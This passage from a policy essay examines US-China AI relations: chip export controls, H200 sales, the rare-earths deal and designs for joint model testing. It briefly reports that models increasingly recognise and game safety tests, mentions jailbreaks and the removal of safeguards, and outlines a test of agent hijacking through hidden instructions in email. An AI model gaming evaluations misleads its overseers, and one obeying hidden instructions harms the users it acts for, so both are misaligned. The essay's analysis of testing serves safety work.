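The easiest change would be for BIS to cite in its rules only the reasons that apply to a particular control, and for officials to stop describing chip restrictions as part of American AI safety policy. Because the chip rules already rest mostly on military grounds, this would change speeches and submissions to Congress more than regulations. The government could not stop Amodei from making the argument, but it could say publicly that it does not share his view.

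Separating the people who work on export controls from those who handle AI talks with China would be harder. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped to shape the chip controls, led the American side at the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. He later joined Anthropic. The roles still overlapped in 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, is also Washington's main spokesman on the AI dialogue with China.

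A different department could run the dialogue, with technical staff who have no part in writing or enforcing export controls. Beijing might still assume, often correctly, that the White House directs all the departments involved. But Chinese engineers discussing a dangerous model would at least not be speaking to the officials who decide whether their employer can rent chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want both sides to limit the talks to narrow technical problems, such as testing models for cyberattack or weapons risks and making their safeguards harder to defeat. The talks would exclude export controls, China's policy on open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models. Negotiators could discuss export controls elsewhere, but they could not offer China better chips in return for limits on its open-weight releases.

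MacCarthy and Schonander also want the separation to work in the other direction. American negotiators should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the purpose of export controls. They could still discuss how to make an open-weight model's safeguards harder to remove, which would help both countries, but they would not press Chinese companies to stop publishing their models.

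This arrangement clearly benefits Washington. The United States controls the chips that China wants, so leaving chips off the agenda protects the American position and keeps a Chinese complaint out of the talks. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object to discussing only the dangers of AI while the export restrictions continued. The separation would look less one-sided if the United States also agreed to regular talks on export controls, even without promising to relax them.

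### Whether separation would cost anything

A government intent on containment could easily drop the safety argument and keep the same controls on military grounds, and the chips would still not reach China. It would give up almost nothing by rewording a rule, whereas limiting its own developers would mean giving up part of its lead.

Dropping safety arguments from export-control justifications may hurt a sincere government more than one seeking containment. If the sincere government's officials believe that chip controls make AI safer, they give up an argument they think is true, while a government seeking containment gives up a pretext. Spence's condition requires a signal to hurt the insincere sender more, so the change of wording is cheap talk by itself.

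Giving up any argument about dangerous AI would also leave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with ample legal grounds for export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls for reasons of national security or foreign policy and exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review. Congress wrote in the act that national security requires American leadership in science and technology.

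Leaving out safety arguments might lose some votes, since some legislators may support chip controls because they fear a reckless race. But arguments about the military threat and the American lead probably win far more votes, and a government could keep using both.

Keeping safety arguments out of export-control justifications would be a costlier signal if the stated reason limited what the government could restrict. BIS exempted recommender systems because it did not think they posed the threat that justified the rule. Congress could apply this principle more widely, for example by requiring BIS to approve chips for a civilian company unless BIS had evidence linking the company to weapons, the armed forces or intelligence services. A government trying to hold back Chinese AI would strongly oppose such a law because it would let many of China's best developers buy or rent chips.

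But a government worried only about the Chinese army might also refuse it. BIS cannot easily tell what a customer does with rented computing power, and a civilian model can have military uses. Passing the law would be a convincing signal from Washington, and for that reason few American governments would pass it.

A narrower promise would protect what China reveals in safety talks. Suppose a Chinese laboratory admits that its new model can hack into power stations and asks how American companies handled the same problem. Under present law, BIS could use that admission as a reason to restrict the laboratory. Congress could forbid export controls based on what is shared in these talks about accidents or dangerous abilities.

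Such a law would deprive a government trying to contain China of useful evidence against Chinese companies, but one concerned only with AI risk would lose less, because it wants the Chinese to report accidents. Beijing could read the law but could not see whether officials passed information along privately, so it would probably start by sharing information that would do it little harm if passed on. The signal would be modest, but it may build enough trust for exchanging warnings.

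Washington could also promise not to use a Chinese AI accident as a reason for new chip controls. The promise would be easy to keep until a Chinese model did serious damage in the United States. A president would then have the best political argument for tightening the controls that he was ever likely to get, and few voters would blame him for using it. Keeping the promise at that point would give Beijing strong evidence that US safety proposals are not containment, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the promise before then.

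### The argument that a lead buys time

Some people think it would be a mistake to keep safety out of the case for export controls, because the controls do serve AI safety. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a lead over autocracies as a buffer that democracies can use to build AI more carefully. A company will hesitate to delay a model for another month of tests if its nearest rival is two weeks behind, but much less if the rival is two years behind.

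The same reasoning applies to defence against cyberattacks. If a Chinese open-weight model as capable as Mythos arrived after the average lag of seven months, defenders would have from April until about November 2026 to repair the weaknesses that Mythos found. Any further delay from chip controls would give them more time to do so before the model's release, after which nobody could recall the copies people had downloaded.

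There is also decent evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. And with a wide enough lead, the United States could slow down without China's agreement, which would resolve Bessent's objection to a pause.

The argument is good, but it depends on Americans using their lead to be careful. For most of the period since October 2022, they used it to build better models. After Amodei published his September essay, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he does not intend to spend the lead on safety tests. Controls may also do harm, because a laboratory short of chips may cut back on testing to save them for training, and Beijing has more reason to build a chip industry that Washington cannot restrict.

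Even so, a government that accepted the argument but kept safety out of its official reasons would be restricting chips partly to gain time while telling China that only military use mattered. Chinese officials have read Amodei's essays and would probably suspect this. If a leaked memo or a former official later confirmed it, they would have proof that Americans conceal their motives when they talk about AI safety. They might then doubt the most important messages, such as an American warning about a dangerous model.

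The Trump administration has less of this problem because it seldom claims that chip controls prevent loss of control of AI, and its officials openly say they want to keep the lead. It could leave safety arguments out of its export rules without hiding much of its reasoning.

A government closer to Amodei's view would do better to admit to Beijing that it restricts chips partly so that American developers can be more careful, and to commit to that by passing a law that makes them slow down. Beijing still could not rule out containment, because the controls would help to replace the lead those developers lost by slowing down. But once it saw Congress impose a real burden on American companies, it could take the safety argument more seriously than it takes Amodei's essay.

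## Selling China more chips as a gesture of good faith

Washington could also ease its export controls, which would give China something useful whatever it thought of American motives. The Trump administration did this twice between late 2025 and early 2026, when it suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies and let Nvidia sell China a better chip.

### The H200 rule

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's H200, a policy known as a presumption of denial. On 15 January it began to judge applications case by case. The change covered the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips, as long as they were already on sale in the United States. It did not cover Nvidia's newer and faster chips. A seller had to meet several conditions:

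- Volume. Sales of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers. The seller also had to show that the exports would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American buyers needed.
- Testing. An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States had to test samples from each shipment there before it left.
- Customer checks. The buyer had to screen its own users and keep out military and other banned ones. The seller had to give BIS a list of remote users with Chinese headquarters or parents.

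Trump had announced in December 2025 that the American government would take 25 per cent of the revenue in return for allowing the sales. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government collected this share through a 25 per cent tariff on foreign-made advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to customers abroad. Chips made in Taiwan had to take that route because the new policy applied only to exports from the United States.

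A similar plan for Nvidia's weaker H20 chip had achieved little in 2025. The US government began issuing licences that July and planned to take 15 per cent of the proceeds. But by late August it had not published a rule for collecting the money, and Nvidia had reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

### What China bought

In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting H200 production (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity" of the chips (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

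By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had been blocking imports. That month it told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the companies had asked for more than twice as many.

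ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

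Sales then rose faster than Nvidia had expected. In the quarter to 26 July they made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, and the company forecast none for the next quarter (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). In that next quarter it sold $2.4 billion worth (Deccan Chronicle (2026), in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). This was only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. If an H200 cost about as much as an H100, the $2.4 billion bought fewer than 80,000 chips.

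On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, although Washington still allowed them. Huang had resigned the week before, in a scandal over a company suspected of supplying restricted chips to Chinese customers. He was back by 4 December, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, do not expect a return to the old policy.

Beijing had several reasons to ration the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Beijing also worried about cybersecurity. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing allowed some purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

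Chinese developers could also get American computing power in other ways. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The licensed H200s would draw roughly a tenth of a gigawatt. Other Chinese companies rented chips abroad, until the November rule on remote access restricted that too. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies expects that rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. If that is roughly right, Washington restricted far more trade in November than the H200 rule had allowed.

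### Why the offer was weak evidence of goodwill

American officials never presented the H200 sales as a gesture of good faith. BIS justified them by the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", and said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Trump presented them as a deal that paid the Treasury.

Supporters also said the sales would keep China dependent. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that Washington should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Many Chinese officials would have heard the remark. A government that wants to contain China could sell it chips for this reason, since a customer that has never learned to do without them is easier to cut off later. The H200 rule therefore does not show whether the government behind it wants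 to contain China.

The offer was also easy to withdraw. The US government had already reversed its decision on the H20 within three months. BIS can change its licensing policy without notice or public comment, and can refuse any application in the meantime. Congress might also intervene. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes pending bills that would give Congress more control over licences and the president less discretion. A Chinese company could keep the H200s it had received but could not count on getting more.

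Some of the conditions created new suspicions. BIS had good reasons to test the chips and ask who would use them, because it wanted to catch disguised upgrades and military customers. But a Chinese security official would see every shipment pass through an American laboratory and American officials receive a list of Chinese companies that depended on the chips.

The sales did not soften China's official position, since the commerce ministry's complaint about an American monopoly on computing power came while the chips were arriving. Beijing's decision to ration the chips is better evidence of distrust, because a government that expected a steady supply would have less need to speed up its own chip industry. But Beijing would ration them even if it fully trusted Washington, to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition.

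### Trading the Affiliates Rule for rare earths

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In September 2025 its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.

Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls and agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. Squire Patton Boggs (2025), a law firm, noted that BIS had only postponed the rule and could bring it back at short notice if it thought China was breaking the agreement.

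The one-year suspension of the rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it, though only to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). China announced a two-month extension of its own waivers the same day (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A week later BIS issued the remote-access rule. Beijing still extended a separate suspension of its restrictions on critical minerals, moving the end date from 27 November to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

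The exchange has therefore worked as a trade, and it survived a serious new American restriction. But a trade doesn't signal good faith, because each side would give something up to get something it wants more, whatever its other intentions.

Suppose a risk-only government loses 2 by suspending the Affiliates Rule, a containing government loses 8, and either gains 10 from access to rare earths. Both will accept the trade, so Beijing cannot tell which one it faces. Now suppose Washington would get only Beijing's trust in return, worth 5 to either government. A risk-only government would still suspend the rule, for a net gain of 3, but a containing government would keep it to avoid a net loss of 3. Beijing could then infer from a suspension that it faces a risk-only government.

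A trade shows how much a government wants what it receives. Beijing learned in 2025 that Washington would drop a control to get rare earths, which gave China a reason to keep its own controls ready. Keeping bargains can also show that a government is reliable, which would help with a later agreement on AI, but a reliable government may still want to contain its rival. The two-month extensions provide little evidence even of reliability, because each side has to keep its word only until January.

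### What relaxing the controls would cost

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how two American policies would affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The result in 2030 depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

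| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless Washington also stops smuggling and unregulated rentals. Rhodium expects a policy between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

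Assuming the American total is the same under both policies, Chinese companies would have 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 under the transactional policy as under the strict one if Chinese production grows slowly, but only about 1.7 times as much if it grows quickly. Allowing 3.4 times as much would be a very large concession, and a government set on the widest possible lead would hate to make it. But the United States would still have at least three times as much compute as China in every case, so a government content with a smaller lead could make the concession and still have the lead it wanted.

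The figures cover more than the H200 sales. The transactional policy relies mainly on rented chips, which American companies still own and could switch off. This gives China computing power now but leaves Washington most of its leverage, so it would reassure Beijing less than the ratios imply.

### Hawks, doves and dependence

Supporters of strict controls object that the chips would help China train AI models regardless of why they were sold. When the administration first moved to relax the controls in 2025, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the move "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick, quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). The argument has become more urgent as AI does more of the work of improving AI. Rhodium describes hawks who think the United States has only months to use its advantage in compute and would let American companies slow down only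 if China did too.

The Chinese companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s even though Chinese chips were on sale, so they evidently thought the American ones would help, which supports the hawks on that point.

Opponents reply that the controls have hurt American companies and pushed China to replace them. An article in Lawfare cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion, and that Chinese companies turned to other suppliers. Tech Policy Press names Huawei as the main beneficiary, since it gained customers and had more reason to invest in research. Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

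This reply is fairly convincing about the past but less so about the future. When Washington offered China a good chip in 2026, Beijing limited purchases to protect its own industry. Once a government has decided it cannot rely on a supplier, a new offer may not change its mind. Renewed sales might slow China's drive for self-reliance somewhat but are unlikely to end it.

If the doves are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly while sales and rentals keep it slow, then by Rhodium's numbers the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. The strict policy would still give the United States a wider lead before then, when hawks expect the lead to matter most. If Chinese production grows at the same speed either way, the strict policy leaves the United States further ahead throughout.

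If Americans sell China chips to stop it from building its own, as the doves argue they should, the sales are a slower form of containment. Beijing's decision to buy a few chips and keep building its own therefore makes sense whether the hawks or the doves win in Washington.

### What kind of relaxation would reveal intent

Relaxing chip export controls would be a credible sign of good faith only if a government trying to contain China would be more reluctant to do it than one concerned only with AI risk. Selling China more chips meets this condition poorly because both governments would have reason to object. The sales would shrink the American lead, which a government seeking containment wants to keep, but they would also help more companies train frontier models, which worries a government that fears AI.

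Selling China the machines for making advanced chips would be much harder to mistake for containment. It would shrink the lead that hawks want to protect, and it would end China's dependence on foreign chips, which doves want to preserve. But no American government is likely to do this. Even one worried about AI would probably refuse, because it would lose one of the few ways to limit the world's compute.

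If Washington wanted to use chips as a signal, it would have to drop the features that made the H200 offer look like a commercial deal. It would take no share of the revenue and ask for nothing in return. It would offer chips recent enough that China hawks would object, and have them delivered quickly, because it could cancel the export licences at any point before the chips arrived. It could keep the ban on military users, since a government worried only about AI risk would want one too. Beijing could count the chips as they arrived, but it would still learn nothing about how seriously Washington took the dangers of AI.

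A smaller step fits the condition better. Congress could permanently exempt companies with no part in advanced AI or weapons from the Affiliates Rule, without asking for rare earths in return. A government worried only about AI has little use for restrictions on a blacklisted company's subsidiary that makes, say, household appliances, while one that wants to hold back Chinese industry in general would lose a useful restriction and something to bargain with. Beijing could verify the exemption by reading the law, and a later president could not undo it alone.

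The sacrifice would be modest, so a government patiently pursuing containment might make it while keeping its chip controls. Beijing could conclude that Washington does not want to hold back every Chinese industry, but it would still have to judge American intentions towards Chinese AI by the remaining controls.

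## Letting each side test the other's models

Washington could offer Chinese experts access to American models instead of American chips. This would reduce an imbalance that is obvious to Beijing. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading models, so the US government can download and test them without asking anyone. Moonshot did so again on 4 November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected to become the best open-weight model in the world. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so Chinese testers can download weaker ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not Claude or the leading versions of GPT.

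### What an evaluator can learn, and what can leak

An evaluator with public access sends a model questions and reads the answers, as any customer can. This is enough to measure how well the model does ordinary work, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safeguards) succeeds. But a model that refuses to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) may still be able to write one. Public access reveals little that a paying customer could not get, though a tester who collects enough answers can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation.

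To find out the most a model can do, evaluators need access to it without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests and run separate filters that block others. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, measured the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters but with the trained refusals in place, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A dishonest tester with that kind of access could use a model to look for security holes in a real company's software.

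Internal records cover what a company trained the model on, how its own staff use it, and what has gone wrong. They can reveal problems that a test misses. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that both American and Chinese models increasingly recognise tests. A record of how a model behaves in ordinary use is therefore a valuable check. But a competitor could use the same files to train a better model, and a spy could use them to learn how the company protects its model.

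An evaluator with the weights can study the model's inner workings, retrain it, and remove its refusals. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that some safety research is impossible without the weights. But a developer that shares them permanently loses control of them, because anyone with a copy can pass it on and run it without oversight.

| Level of access | US government, to leading Chinese models | Chinese government, to leading American models |
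|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Not officially, where companies refuse to serve China |
| Safeguards removed | Yes, by running the weights without the developer's filters | No |
| Internal records | No | No |
| Weights | Yes, for open-weight models | No |

The US government has little reason to bargain for models it can already download, but China could still offer internal records and access to models before release. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published their results on 23 July, but they ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. If Moonshot had given them full access a month earlier, they could have tested K3 properly while the company could still change it.

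### What Washington has found in Chinese models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI had published five by the end of July 2026, the last with UK AISI.

| Chinese model | Published | Abilities | Safeguards and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
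| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits |
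| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% on a test of building exploits | Did not stop attempts at hacking |

Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent on a test in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent. The test contained 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The top American models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, in 20 cases on average, while K3 achieved it in none.

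The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so anyone who downloaded the weights four days later could have a model that sometimes breaks into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

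These are serious tests. CAISI describes its methods, chooses its benchmarks before it sees the results, and checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's scores. It also reports results that are favorable to the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of the publicly known attacks it tried.

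Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, could still fairly object to the comparison of safeguards. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may add to its own service, but tested the American models with their filters on. CAISI acknowledges that testing Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison reflects how an American company that downloads the model would use it, but is weaker evidence of how Z.ai protects its own customers.

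American officials have not treated the tests as neutral science. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the first one, "The report is clear that American AI dominates," and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement appears in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A Chinese official who read the statement would reasonably conclude that Washington was using safety tests to sell American models.

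Beijing does not seem to have replied officially to any of the tests, but Chinese commentators have attacked similar American scrutiny. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Editors at the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng, which translated the proposal, wrote that the report's "security threats" were ultimately a way to lobby for suppressing China, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026).

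On 22 July, the day before the K3 results came out, Zhou Mi accused American politicians of anxiety and a hegemonic mindset because Scott Bessent had threatened to investigate whether Chinese models were copies of American ones. The article that carried the accusation, Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), also repeated a Xinhua report that K3 was close to the world's leading closed models in overall intelligence. The Xinhua report and the American result may both be right, since a model can be strong in general and poor at hacking. But each public heard only the assessment that suited its own side, and a joint test could have given both publics the same assessment.

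### The request for Claude Mythos

Anthropic's refusal to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos was easy to defend, as was the absence of Chinese institutions from Project Glasswing. An evaluator needs the same access a thief would need, with few safeguards, to find out what Mythos can do.

From June, Anthropic could no longer decide alone, because the US government had restricted foreign access to the company's best models. The analyst Paul Triolo said Chinese access was "politically radioactive" in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, although they accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves.

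A Chinese think tank had little chance of getting access to American models before release, since even Britain, an American ally whose institute tests models alongside CAISI, has had trouble getting it. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI before release, and that some in the British government feared companies were falling in line with American protectionism. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, presented the report to Global Times readers as a sign of spreading mistrust.

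Anthropic could have made a smaller offer by inviting a Chinese institution to name open-source programs it depends on, running Mythos on them, and sending any repairs to their maintainers. The institution would have benefited from the repairs without having access to the model. American defenders would have gained too, because banks in Shanghai and New York use much of the same open-source software. This would not have worked for private software, because no Chinese bank would send its code to an American AI company. It also would have shown Chinese scientists how capable Mythos is only through the flaws it found.

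### One exchange, step by step

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They wanted to agree on a measurement method before relying on it in a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control. A first exchange of AI tests could be similarly modest.

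1. Choose the subject. Agent hijacking would be a good one. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, reads and obeys them. Companies in both countries want to prevent this, and measuring it does not require a model to build weapons. The test would leave out politics, since CAISI treats repeating the Communist Party's positions as a defect while Chinese regulators expect something close to it. Each side would enter a current model.

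2. Write the questions. The two sides agree on a format and publish some examples. Each then writes half of the real scenarios and gives them, sealed, to the operator of the test, so that neither developer can train its model on them beforehand.

3. Choose the operator and the site. Singapore is a plausible host, since its AI Verify Foundation already has a testing platform. The American weights stay in an American data centre, and the operator reaches the model over a secure connection. Engineers from both countries first inspect the testing software for hidden functions. The Open Skies Treaty had a similar rule: countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other with sensors of an agreed sharpness, and the country below could inspect the aircraft before take-off.

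4. Check which model is answering. A company could quietly connect a weaker or more cautious version. The operator therefore begins with a test on which the model's score is already known. It has to be one that separates good models from slightly better ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview and the less capable Opus 4.8 were 92.9 and 90.9 per cent, which is too close to tell them apart. No such check can rule out a version prepared specially for the occasion.

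5. Run the test. The operator sends both models the same scenarios, up to an agreed number. Observers from both governments see the scores as they come in, but only the operator sees the full answers.

6. Report the results. The operator gives each successful attack only to the developer of the model it worked on, with time to fix the flaw. The governments then publish one report, with the results for both models side by side and any disagreement about what they mean.

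Because the American developer hosts its own model, it could record the questions, so each set would be usable in only one test. More secure arrangements may become practical. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of test environments that keep the questions private, and NIST is launching a sequestered testbed for researchers who evaluate AI.

Both governments would also have to trust the operator, whose computers would hold attacks that work on leading models. Chinese and American spies would have good reason to break into them. The operator could limit that danger by deleting each attack as soon as the developer had it.

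### Cheaper ways to cooperate

Joint testing is ambitious for a first step. Bucknall and colleagues compared four technical areas in which rivals might cooperate. They considered whether work in each area would advance dangerous abilities, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage. They judged that cooperation would be easier on methods for verifying claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. A government can agree on what counts as an incident without revealing anything about its best model.

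| Form | What could leak | What Beijing could check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test through an operator | The model's answers, if someone hacks the operator | The scores of whichever model the company connected |
| Swapping test methods | Ways to draw out or train dangerous abilities | Whether American tests are serious |
| Testing in parallel to a common standard | Very little | Whether Americans publish results in the agreed form |
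| Sharing results only | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Swapping test methods means exchanging the questions, the software that runs them, and the techniques that get the best performance out of a model. The techniques are the most sensitive of these. Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built the same instruction into some of their products. A method for bringing out a model's full hacking ability could be just as useful to someone who wants to hack. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that a developer can use a cyberattack test to train a model in the skill the test measures.

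This is a good reason to keep some tests private, but the United States and Britain have already published a lot. Carnegie Mellon University released the exploit test that CAISI ran on Kimi K3, and UK AISI's software for running evaluations is open to everyone, so China would gain little from being formally given either. CAISI's most informative tests are unpublished, and they are informative partly because developers have never seen them. If CAISI gave them to Beijing and Chinese developers obtained them, the tests would soon be worthless.

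MacCarthy and Schonander favour parallel steps, including testing in which each country examines its own models by an agreed method and publishes the results. RAND thinks it safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", the levels of ability at which a model becomes a serious concern. Americans might also learn from discussing incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of it by January 2025.

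The two countries may have enough in common to write such a standard. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since withdrawn Biden's order on AI safety, one of their main American sources, and often avoids the word "safety".

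The simplest option is for each side to share its results and trust the other's, but developers' own figures can mislead. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used a different set of tests, some unpublished, and put the gap at eight months. The two estimates could differ even if DeepSeek reported its scores accurately, because a company can choose legitimate benchmarks on which its model happens to do well.

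Moonshot provides a more encouraging example. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured the new model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Americans worried about open-weight models should welcome that. But until the weights came out, nobody outside Moonshot could check whether the ability would return with a little retraining, and by then it was too late to ask for changes.

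Cold War governments shared some safety technology without a joint test. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. RAND thinks earlier contact between American and Soviet experts also helped, while a lack of such contact hindered similar assistance to China and Pakistan.

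Most AI safety techniques are harder to separate from the rest of the technology than a lock is from a warhead. A method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to an army. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks.

### Distillation and the mood in Washington

Any exchange would take place during a dispute over copying. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had been distilling models such as Claude and GPT on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions and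 bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the next day that she had not read the specific reports. She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry was more combative. Chen and Li report that it called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

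The ministry is right that the technique is legitimate, as the American agencies accept. But its argument does not address their complaint about unauthorised accounts. Chinese developers let others use their published models, while the American companies' terms forbid the conduct the agencies described.

If the agencies are right, a short test of hijacking would add very little to what Chinese companies have already collected, but a test of hacking could add a lot. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at their simulated network, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). If Chinese testers did the same with an American model and kept everything, they could have up to a billion tokens showing how it plans and carries out an attack, and they could train a Chinese model on them. So only scores should leave the operator's computers.

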